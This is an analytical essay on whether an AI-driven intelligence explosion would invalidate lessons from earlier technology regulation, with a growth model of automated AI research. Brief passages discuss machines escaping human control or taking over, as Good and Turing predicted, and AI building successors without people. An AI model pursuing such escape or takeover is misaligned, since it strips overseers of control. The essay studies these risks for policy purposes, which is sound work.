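# Whether an intelligence explosion would invalidate the lessons of earlier technology regulation

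## What the question is and what an intelligence explosion would be

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) draw on what earlier officials learned from regulating nuclear power, aircraft, genetic engineering, encryption and the internet. An intelligence explosion would be a sharp acceleration in which AI speeds up its own development, so that years of progress happen in months or less. None has happened yet, and no one knows whether one will. If one did, some of the earlier lessons might no longer be useful, because the officials who learned them mostly had time to study what they were regulating.

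Arms control gives an idea of that pace. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), cite the treaty as evidence that states can verify restraint in a complex technology. But they add that the infrastructure and trust behind such regimes took decades to build, and they write of AI that "We don't have that long." An official in charge of AI might have months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that if AI progress were ten times faster than it is now, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. An agency that spent a year writing a rule would then publish it after ten years' worth of progress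 at today's pace.

### Good's argument and Vinge's

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by claiming that human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent" machine early. Such a machine could far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, and better ones than itself. Its successors could do the same. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*,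 observes that people who quote this passage almost always drop the proviso.

Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. A machine could design a better successor and still need twenty years to do it if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Good's argument also assumes a more capable machine than present-day versions do. His machine outdoes people at everything, whereas a system skilled only at AI research might be enough to start the process. He thought ultraintelligence would more likely than not arrive before 2000, but it did not. He expected it to transform society "in an unimaginable way".

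Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made that last thought central to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He argued that once greater-than-human minds drove progress, it would speed up and would include creating still greater minds in still less time. He compared this with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster than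 people do would open a similar gap. Vinge called the event the Singularity, the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The word is still used, more loosely than "intelligence explosion", for any transition so fast and deep that past experience is no longer a guide.

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. In that case, he expected computer hardware to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of its design. But if the Singularity could happen, he thought it would, even if every government in the world feared it. He argued that advances in automation bring advantages (economic, military, "even artistic") so compelling that forbidding them by law "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He was no more hopeful about locking a finished machine away, or about building strict rules into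 it, since competition would favour abler machines without such rules. He thought people could still choose how the Singularity starts and try to make it less harmful, though he admitted that the right way to do so may not be obvious.

Good came to share the pessimism. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good wrote that "survival" in his opening sentence should probably read "extinction", because international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over.

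Vinge's remark about laws is already a discouraging lesson about regulation. He supported it by appealing to human competitiveness, not by listing failed bans, and it holds only if somebody else is able to build the forbidden thing, wants to, and is beyond the reach of the law. Vinge also expects every model to fail, yet he predicts how governments will fare from long experience of human rivalry. The two views are compatible if the models fail only once superhuman minds arrive. Until then, the competitors are ordinary companies and states, so many lessons from earlier regulation could still apply, including some Vinge did not consider.

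### What the term covers

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on an explosion driven by software improvements alone. Better algorithms, data and code can speed up the next round of research almost at once, while better chips must first be manufactured. With or without hardware improvements, the acceleration comes from automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering needed to make new AI systems, and each generation enlarges the workforce that builds the next.

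This definition concerns the speed of AI progress, but some writers mean something wider. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, 53% of respondents gave at least even odds to technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years because AI had automated most research, according to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also consider technology as a whole, and expect a century's worth of progress in a decade. Chan and colleagues caution that even AI that surpassed people generally might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for unusual materials and compliance with regulation all take time. The distinction matters a great deal for regulators, because an explosion confined to AI would change what they regulate within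 months, but might change factories, hospitals and power grids much more slowly.

Human-level AI is also distinct from an intelligence explosion, because it is a level of ability rather than a rate of change. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) distinguish three claims: that people may well build human-level AI this century, that vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow through an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two, for instance because they think research gets harder as fast as the number of researchers grows. An explosion could also begin with systems that are expert at AI research but mediocre at much else. Chan and colleagues expect that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics or computer security, long before it does so in general, which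 would give society more time to respond.

Under this definition, an intelligence explosion need not involve a machine that seizes power. Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control at some stage, but Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists that prediction separately from Good's mechanism. Chan and colleagues treat loss of control as one risk that an explosion would make worse. An explosion could also stay entirely under its owners' control, in which case the worry would be how much power they had. Nor does an explosion have to centre on a single machine. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes the process as already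 under way in a dispersed form, with specialised tools taking over routine research tasks and people combining the tools into larger workflows.

Writers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion would have a recognisable beginning. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the term implies a trigger at a discrete point. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026), expects AI research to be automated without any single distinct event, and almost entirely out of public view. Ball's view fits better with what AI companies now report, which is that AI's share of their own work has grown month by month. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet found a precise way to measure the onset, which is a problem for any law meant to take effect when an explosion starts.

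### Three futures

How much of the old experience survives depends on how fast AI goes on improving, and three cases span the range.

In the case of steady progress, AI keeps improving for years at about the pace of late 2026. That pace is fairly fast, and AI reached it only recently. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) presents strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, an acceleration its researchers attribute to reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer).

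The next case is a step change. Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional, describes it most clearly. Before reasoning models, new models came every six to nine months, and afterwards every three or four. Automated research might produce another jump of that size, with noticeably better models every month or two. Ball calls this the bearish case, the one for people who doubt that automation will matter much. He compares it to one sports car passing at 200 miles per hour and then another at 300. The difference is enormous to the driver, but a bystander may not notice it. Similarly, policymakers could live through the early part of a step change and conclude that nothing had happened.

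In the full intelligence explosion Ball describes, unsolved research problems are suddenly solved and AI becomes reliable on long tasks. Something that deserves to be called superintelligence appears within a few months, or at most a couple of years, after automated research begins in earnest.

Ball thinks the most likely outcome falls between the step change and the explosion, and regards the uncertainty as the most important fact for policymakers. Anthropic's authors instead divide the future by who does the work: the trend stalls, efficiency gains compound while people still choose the research directions, or AI systems build their own successors without people. They think a stall is unlikely and compounding gains are the likely course. For a regulator, a stall would be an easier form of steady progress, while compounding gains could produce a step change or something faster. Chan and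 colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, but are probably getting close.

### What it means for a lesson to fail

An essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, considers three possibilities for AI. It argues that in a singularity "policymaking loses its footing entirely", so planning for one would be like revising the tax code during a zombie apocalypse. If AI turns out more like the industrial or digital revolutions, "the script already exists": limited regulation, strong research universities, markets and the rule of law. The essay gives most of its attention to a possibility between these, a change in the deep structure of society within one lifetime. It offers a useful example of such a change from the fourteenth century.

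After the Black Death killed between 30% and 50% of England's people, lawmakers used the Statute of Labourers of 1351 to try to freeze wages and imprison workers who changed jobs, but enforcement failed. English landowners were right about the centuries before, when most people stayed bound to the land and had few real opportunities elsewhere, but the plague had removed the conditions that made it practical to hold people in place.

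A lesson from regulation is a claim that some measure had a certain result under certain conditions. One example is that investigating air crashes makes flying safer. This depends on investigators being able to get at the wreckage, and on airlines still flying the same type of aircraft when the findings come out. If manufacturers replaced every type every month, the findings would describe aircraft that nobody flew any more. The lesson would be invalid for that world but still true of the actual history of aviation. To prove it false, a historian would have to show that the investigations never had the effect people credit them with.

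When a condition fails, the old evidence for a measure no longer holds. The measure may still work for some other reason, but its supporters need a new argument for it. Discouraging lessons can lose their support in the same way. Vinge's warning that a ban merely hands the technology to someone else would be much weaker if rival states could check on one another. Governments can sometimes restore a failed condition. For example, a law requiring companies to report what they do internally would bring back some of the visibility that other rules depend on.

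Most of the lessons that governments apply to AI depend on at least one of four conditions. The first is that officials have enough time to watch a technology, write rules for it and amend them before it changes beyond recognition. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare their measures beforehand. The second is that accidents are recoverable, so that a society survives its first failures and can learn from them. The most extreme risk that Chan and colleagues list is human extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from it. The third is that regulators can see the conduct they are supposed to correct, but AI companies use their newest systems internally before anyone outside has access to them. The fourth is that the state is stronger than those it regulates. According to Chan and colleagues, courts, fines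 and inspections work as checks only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others.

These conditions would not all fail at the same time. A step change would first shorten the time available to respond, and might leave the balance of power between companies and the state much as it was. Visibility depends less on speed than on where the work happens, and it is already poor. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators a company must report, a gap that would matter even if progress never sped up.

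## What earlier technology regulation is said to teach

People arguing about how to regulate AI often cite the same few cases: civil aviation, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the early internet, encryption products, and a 1992 American law about copying music at home. They draw a lesson from each case, and two opposing lessons from some. Most of these lessons depend on one or more of the four conditions (time, recoverable accidents, visibility and a stronger state).

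### Civil aviation and nuclear power

Flying is very safe, though it could easily be very dangerous. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on four decades of managing dangerous technologies, counts aviation among the successes, with fatal accidents in long-term decline. Engineers built several layers of backup into equipment, procedures and training, so that one failure rarely becomes a catastrophe. The industry also keeps careful records of failures that kill nobody. Because aircraft designs are highly standardised, what one operator learns from a fault is useful to the others. The usual lesson is that a society can make a hazardous technology safe by studying its failures and using the findings to improve later designs.

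In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) draw a different lesson from commercial aviation. They argue that the agencies already in charge of each industry are the best ones to regulate AI there. That works for AI in a cockpit or a control tower, but it offers less guidance on a company that uses AI to build more AI, because such a company may not belong to any industry that an agency oversees.

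A more ambitious plan for aviation failed. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on three histories of technology, recounts how British and American internationalists wanted to take aviation away from national governments, and perhaps have an international air force keep the peace. By 1944, when the wartime allies met at Dumbarton Oaks to plan the United Nations, enthusiasm had faded. The compromise was that states would lend their own forces to the Security Council. A similar plan for atomic energy also failed. Governments accepted more modest international oversight of both technologies but would not hand over the technologies themselves.

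In the 1970s, many people saw nuclear power as the leading example of an unmanageable catastrophic risk. Regulators and operators responded with redundant safety systems, much as in aviation, and most of the feared deaths did not occur. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the projected radiation deaths as zero for the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and roughly zero for Fukushima in 2011, though the Fukushima evacuation killed about fifty ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident in 1986, and projections put later cancer deaths at about 4,000. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone.

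Critics of regulation conclude from such figures that the rules did more harm than the reactors. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, find this argument fairly persuasive. They write that regulatory barriers kept nuclear power from competing on cost, and that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. But they add that the argument applies only to power stations, because hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons.

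The death toll may be low because the rules were strict, so it does not show that they were too strict. *Social Control of Technological Risks* allows that nuclear safety may include too much precaution, but warns that a few decades may be too short to judge a risk of rare disasters. The comparison with coal also depends on the size of the worst accident. It favours looser rules if Chernobyl was close to the worst case, as the article says. The same calculation might favour stricter rules for a technology whose worst accident could kill millions.

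### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer in people. Leading researchers halted some of their experiments, and a committee of scientists then asked colleagues around the world to do the same until the hazards were better understood. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, reports that university and industrial laboratories everywhere complied. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists, officials and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that the research should resume under specific restrictions, and US guidelines adopted many of their recommendations the same year. People who cite Asilomar usually conclude that researchers can voluntarily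 pause dangerous work while they agree on safeguards.

The next attempt went worse. By 2013 scientists had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a much more precise gene-editing tool that made it possible to alter human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit. Researchers soon called for a moratorium on such changes, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos. Other researchers had known about the work and not stopped it. The scientist went to prison for breaking Chinese regulations, but when researchers proposed a global moratorium in 2019, many leading scientists opposed it.

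Vermeer attributes the difference to who was involved and what they had to agree on. In 1975, a small community of researchers faced a narrow technical question about safety. Editing embryos also raised ethical questions, and it involved many more people and much more money. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that public funding gave governments strong leverage over the early research. It also suggests that Asilomar's good outcome could reflect either sound judgement or luck, because nobody could calculate the danger beforehand.

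### The internet, encryption and home taping

The US government paid for much of the early internet but left its design largely to engineers. The Defense Department funded the first research, and the National Science Foundation ran the main network in the 1980s and encouraged private companies to build their own. In 1995 the foundation stopped funding the network, and private companies took over. Engineers circulated proposals openly and settled technical standards by consensus. Vermeer suggests that this may be the best example of governance led by the private sector, and Winter and Bullock think the hands-off approach has held up well.

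The government took a hands-off approach to regulating the internet, though it was also an early funder and an important first customer. The approach had drawbacks. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a private standards body, once refused a US request to change protocols in a way that would have helped lawful surveillance. *Silicon Sovereigns* points out that the internet's openness also allowed the spread of tools for surveillance and for making money from people's attention. Most importantly, few people saw the early internet as a threat to human safety or national security, so officials could leave it alone at little apparent risk. Its example is therefore weaker support for leaving alone a technology that its own developers call dangerous.

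Until the 1970s, the US government had a near-monopoly on encryption. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing access to them. It tried to cut off research funding and failed. It then warned a professional society that a planned symposium would break arms-export rules, and Congress held hearings about the pressure on scientists. In 1979 the NSA tried talking to universities instead, and they agreed on when the agency could review research.

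That agreement did not last. Over the next two decades banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption, while the government kept treating strong encryption products as munitions and restricting their export. Companies felt shut out of the decisions. In 1996 a report from the National Academies concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks, and within a few years the government had lifted most of the restrictions.

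Vermeer judges that the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that determined users got it anyway, including those the NSA worried about most. There is some evidence that American software firms lost business to foreign rivals. The controls also made people less safe, because developers built a deliberately weak "export-grade" option into some standards. In 2023, security researchers were still finding holes linked to that practice, in a radio system that emergency services use. The lesson drawn from this is that governments cannot contain software and knowledge for long.

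The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 has become a favourite warning against regulating too early. It targeted digital audio tape, which makes nearly perfect copies, whereas each successive copy of an ordinary cassette sounds worse. The music industry saw digital tape as a threat to its existence, according to DisCo's *The D.C. Circuit Rejects Sweeping Interpretation of Audio Home Recording Act*. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) estimates that tens or even hundreds of millions of people already taped music. Congress did not want to expose them to ruinous lawsuits, so it instead required manufacturers and importers of digital recorders to pay royalties and to build in a system that limited copies of copies.

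Digital tape never caught on with the public. People instead began to copy music on personal computers, which the Act did not cover. The record companies tried to apply the Act to the Rio, a pocket-sized player that took music files from a computer, but lost in a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999). The Act dealt with machines that copied a "digital musical recording", meaning an object that held only sounds and material incidental to them. A computer's hard drive also holds programs, so the Act did not cover copying from one. The computer was not a recorder under the Act either, because its primary purpose was not to copy music. A lower court had objected that any device could then escape the law by passing music through a computer. The appeals court accepted that this might be so, but wrote that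 the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole."

Winter and Bullock cite the Act as an attempt at foresight that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. The ruling complicates their account a little. Congress had considered personal computers, and a Senate report said that a typical one would fall outside the law. Lawmakers seem to have misjudged how soon computers would matter more than the device they regulated. The part of the Act that aged badly was tied to that device. Another part, which protects people who copy music for their own use, did not depend on tape, and the judges thought the Rio served that purpose well. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sees the same pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which a breakthrough causes wonder, then fear, then special laws that protect established companies and soon break down.

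### How RAND compares four of the cases with AI

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people had already proposed copying parts of their governance for AI. The comparison covers how dangerous each technology is, whether it has both military and civilian uses, how hard it is to enter the field, and whether it involves anything physical that a government can control.

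Nuclear technology resembles AI in its military value, in the expertise and resources it demands, and in the fear that it could cause a global catastrophe. But efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrate on things that inspectors can track, such as uranium, tests and missiles. The end product of AI development is digital, and anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, can copy them. In this respect AI is closer to encryption and the internet, though Vermeer expects AI to pose larger risks than encryption, and people have worried about AI's dangers from the beginning. Genetic engineering resembles AI in that private developers lead the work and researchers themselves often raise the alarm. But geneticists broadly agreed that the risks were real, and Vermeer finds no such agreement about AI. He cites the 2023 open letter calling for a pause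 in training the most powerful systems, a call that even many signatories promptly ignored.

The study then matches the cases to three possible kinds of AI. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency might work. If it poses little danger, the internet is the better model. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer recommends the approach taken to genetic engineering, with trusted scientific bodies helping researchers agree on rules. He warns against repeating the aggressive controls on encryption. The study concludes that AI resembles all of these cases but matches none of them exactly.

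Across the four cases, governance worked best where the people involved agreed on norms and kept agreeing, where governments worked with private developers, and where there was something physical to control. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but the history of encryption supports all three points, since the controls began to fail as agreement broke down and software spread.

The comparison treats the kind of AI as something officials can observe before they choose a regulatory model. An intelligence explosion would make that harder. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so many companies might be able to build by December what only a few could build in January. Officials could set up an agency suited to expensive AI just as AI became cheap. Vermeer advises them to watch for changes and be ready to adapt, which works only if they have time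 to do so.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Two more general findings rest on many cases. The first comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. The harms become clear only after people have used it widely, and by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The technology has become "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that changing it is extremely difficult (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). Companies have invested in it, workers depend on it, and both resist new rules.

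Collingridge thought technology could be controlled despite the dilemma. Because predictions are unreliable, he wanted societies to prefer technologies they could correct later. That meant keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small installations to a few large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

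*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against the decades since 1980 and finds it real but often manageable. Regulation was easier when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of engine produces exhaust whose effects on the air chemists already understand. It was much slower and more bitter when scientists first had to discover how the harm happened, as in the 1970s, when they found that chemicals thought harmless were destroying the ozone layer. Regulation was also difficult when the effects depended on how people chose to use a technology, or when one name covered many different things. The article puts AI in the last group.

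Even successful regulation often came only after harm had been done. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators made them clean up the exhaust. The article treats this as a success only if nature does not collapse suddenly before the rules are in place, which is another form of the condition that accidents be recoverable.

The second finding, the pacing problem, is that technology tends to change faster than the laws and agencies that govern it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant argues this in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert 2011). He documents exponential growth in computing and biological knowledge, and argues that the legal system rests on a static view of technology. In one of his examples, Congress tied a set of air pollution clean-up requirements to a particular ozone standard. The same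 statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically, but Congress made no provision for what would happen to the requirements after an update, when taking them literally would be absurd.

Marchant also finds that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades, so the gap has widened as technology sped up and the institutions slowed down. His suggested remedies include laws that expire on a set date, compulsory periodic reviews, faster rule-making, and broad principles in place of detailed instructions. Each depends on a review happening before the technology has changed several times over.

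Collingridge's dilemma is easy to confuse with the pacing problem, which is that law would arrive late even if every harm were obvious. Parliaments that acted overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because they would not know what to forbid. An intelligence explosion would make the pacing problem worse almost by definition, but its effect on Collingridge's dilemma is less clear. Officials would have less time to learn about each new system before the next one replaced it. But people might not become dependent on any one system in a few months, especially if businesses adopted AI as gradually as they once adopted electricity. The companies that build AI could still become entrenched, even if none of their products did.

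### Where the lessons conflict

Together, the lessons do not form a coherent policy. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that policymakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long, because good rules come from experience. Collingridge's dilemma implies that this experience may come too late to use. The early internet is the standard example of the benefits of waiting, but Vermeer uses it to illustrate Collingridge's dilemma. If its designers had built the system of internet addresses differently at the start, authoritarian governments might have found censorship harder, but changing the system later was much more difficult.

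Writers also disagree about what to regulate. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends rules aimed at the uses and effects of AI rather than its technical details, because many of the rules officials designed over the past decade for predictive AI, which makes forecasts and classifications, fit poorly once AI began to generate text and images. Vermeer's history suggests controlling physical things, since controls on software and knowledge tend to fail. For AI, the obvious candidate is advanced computer chips, which would be controlled regardless of how their owners use them.

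Governments can regulate both a technology's inputs and its uses, as they do when they safeguard uranium and license reactors. In an intelligence explosion, a rule about uses would miss much of what matters if the most important use of AI is research inside the company that built it. A rule about chips would still apply to that research, but it would restrain it less as better software got more out of the same hardware.

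Winter and Bullock try to avoid the conflict over timing by separating preparation from regulation. They propose hiring experts, setting up secure testing and gathering information now, while holding off on most restrictive rules until the evidence is clearer. This helps with the delay from building institutions, which takes years, but it cannot supply evidence that does not yet exist.

The cases are also a selective sample. Opponents of regulation cite home taping and nuclear power, while supporters cite aviation. An intelligence explosion therefore could not confirm or discredit "the lessons of history" as a whole.

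### Lessons that need none of the four conditions

A few lessons seem likely to hold even if the four conditions fail. The most important is that competing firms spend too little on safety. Kolt (2024) gives two reasons to expect this of AI companies: the leading ones are under heavy pressure to outpace their rivals, and they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. Neither reason depends on slow progress, survivable accidents, well-informed regulators or a strong state. If regulators knew less and had less power, companies would have even less reason to be careful.

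But this lesson depends on companies having rivals, and an intelligence explosion might put one company so far ahead that it faced little pressure from them. That company could then slow down, though most of the harm from a mistake would still fall on other people. The lesson also applies only if those who take the risk do not suffer most of the damage. In a large enough disaster, the owners and staff would be among the victims, which gives them a selfish reason for caution, but they might still ignore everyone else's losses.

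Aviation is weak evidence against this lesson. Airlines compete and flying is extremely safe, but they compete under strict rules that apply to all of them and have no serious political opposition. Their record shows that competition and safety can go together under regulation, but it is little evidence of what airlines would do without it. The dirty cars are better evidence, since manufacturers sold them for years while other people breathed the exhaust. Kolt's argument is about incentives and does not measure how far AI companies underspend on safety, but the lesson holds at any speed of progress, provided that companies have rivals and can leave others to bear the damage.

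The warning from home taping also doesn't depend on any of the conditions. A law tied to one device goes out of date when the device does, and faster progress makes this happen sooner. The same is true of the main lesson from encryption, since nobody can recall software once it has spread. But speed could change how much a leak matters. In an intelligence explosion, a stolen model might soon fall behind the best systems, unless the thieves used it to do their own AI research.

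These lessons all describe how things go wrong. Lessons about fixing problems are more fragile, because they apply only if somebody notices the problem, has time to act and can enforce the solution.

The table lists the main lessons, the best case for each, and which of the four conditions it needs.

| Lesson | Best case | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Study failures and build the findings into later designs | Civil aviation | Time; recoverable accidents; visibility |
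| Overly strict safety rules can cost more lives than they save | Nuclear power compared with coal | Recoverable accidents |
| Researchers can pause risky work while they agree on safeguards | Asilomar and recombinant DNA | Time; visibility, at least among the researchers |
| Wait for evidence of harm before making rules | The early internet | Time; recoverable accidents |
| Act before a technology becomes entrenched | The car | Time; a stronger state |
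| Regulate uses, through the agencies that already oversee them | AI in commercial aviation | Time; visibility; a stronger state |
| Control physical materials | Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons | Visibility; a stronger state |
| Do not tie a law to one device | The Audio Home Recording Act | None |
| Nobody can recall software or knowledge that has spread | Encryption products | None |
| Competing firms spend too little on safety | Car exhaust before regulation | None, but firms must have rivals and others must bear the harm |

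## How fast AI progress could become: the model and the evidence so far

How soon the four conditions would fail depends on how much AI can speed up its own development. An AI company gives research tasks to its newest system and runs as many copies as its computers allow. The copies and the human staff find better algorithms, data and code, which the company uses to build a system that is more efficient, more capable, or both. The company can run more copies of a more efficient system on the same computers, and a more capable one can take over tasks that people were still doing. The company then uses the new system for the next round of research.

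Earlier technologies have also helped to improve themselves. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of the research it does. As AI systems replace people on a growing share of research tasks, each advance in software speeds up more of the research than the last one did.

Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They start from the roughly ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. They take a researcher's working day to be about 500,000 tokens, which is what models wrote in runs of up to eight hours in one set of research tests. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the figure for a day's work is wrong by a factor of ten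 either way.

Even with a workforce of that size, progress would accelerate only if the workforce grew faster than the problems got harder. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers because the easy improvements came first. AI researchers have used up some easy gains too, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

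### When growth accelerates

Chan and colleagues answer it with a formula that economists use to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, progress speeds up by less because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, each further 1% improvement takes more labour than the last.

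In the model, once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so software twice as good supplies twice as much labour. The percentage growth rate of A then varies with A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. The growth rate stays constant if r is exactly 1 and falls if r is below 1.

Ho and Whitfill estimated these quantities from the history of three subfields of AI research, with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the three gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from recent estimates that software improvements alone double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. The second doubling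 would take about 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth two weeks. All nine would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

If r were exactly 1, the same nine doublings would take about 40 months. But r could also be below 1. The 90% credible intervals (ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true value, given the model and data) extend down to 0.73 in one subfield and 0.38 in another, while the third subfield's interval starts at 1.07. If r were 0.73 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would slow down even with AI doing all the research. Each doubling would take about 21% longer than the one before, and nine of them would take about eight years.

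The formula cannot describe the end of an explosion. If doubling times kept shrinking by the same proportion, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. In reality, researchers must solve some problems in sequence, and computers have limited speed. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Economists have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than anything in the worked example.

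The estimates of r also have problems. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published in a subfield, which leaves out contributors from neighbouring fields. Their data come from years when companies were also buying much more computing power, so some of the progress they credit to research may have come from that extra computing power, which would make their estimates of r too high. They also measured how efficiently companies train models, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently the models run.

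Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates ignore improvements that companies make to a model after its main training. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of researchers, but a genius may be able to do work that no number of mediocre researchers could.

### What could hold the loop back

The worked example leaves out data, computing power for experiments, training time, and tasks that AI cannot do. Any of these could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

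Researchers need computers to test their ideas. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of computers stays roughly fixed while the number of automated researchers grows rapidly, so the researchers might have to wait for machines. Whitfill and Wu examined this problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that no software-driven explosion is possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms alone would not solve this, because in that analysis they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

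But experiments may not need to grow that much. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and AI might get better at making these predictions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities. This suggests that software can improve AI substantially without much bigger training runs. But Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

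Data may be a smaller obstacle for AI research than for other fields. Internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics and programming, companies now have models generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. AI research suits this method because a system can make a change and test whether it helped. In biology, the equivalent test may be a slow laboratory experiment.

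Tasks that resist automation are harder to assess, because the worked example assumes that none are left. Tadepalli (2026) drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Most earlier models merge the two, which implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

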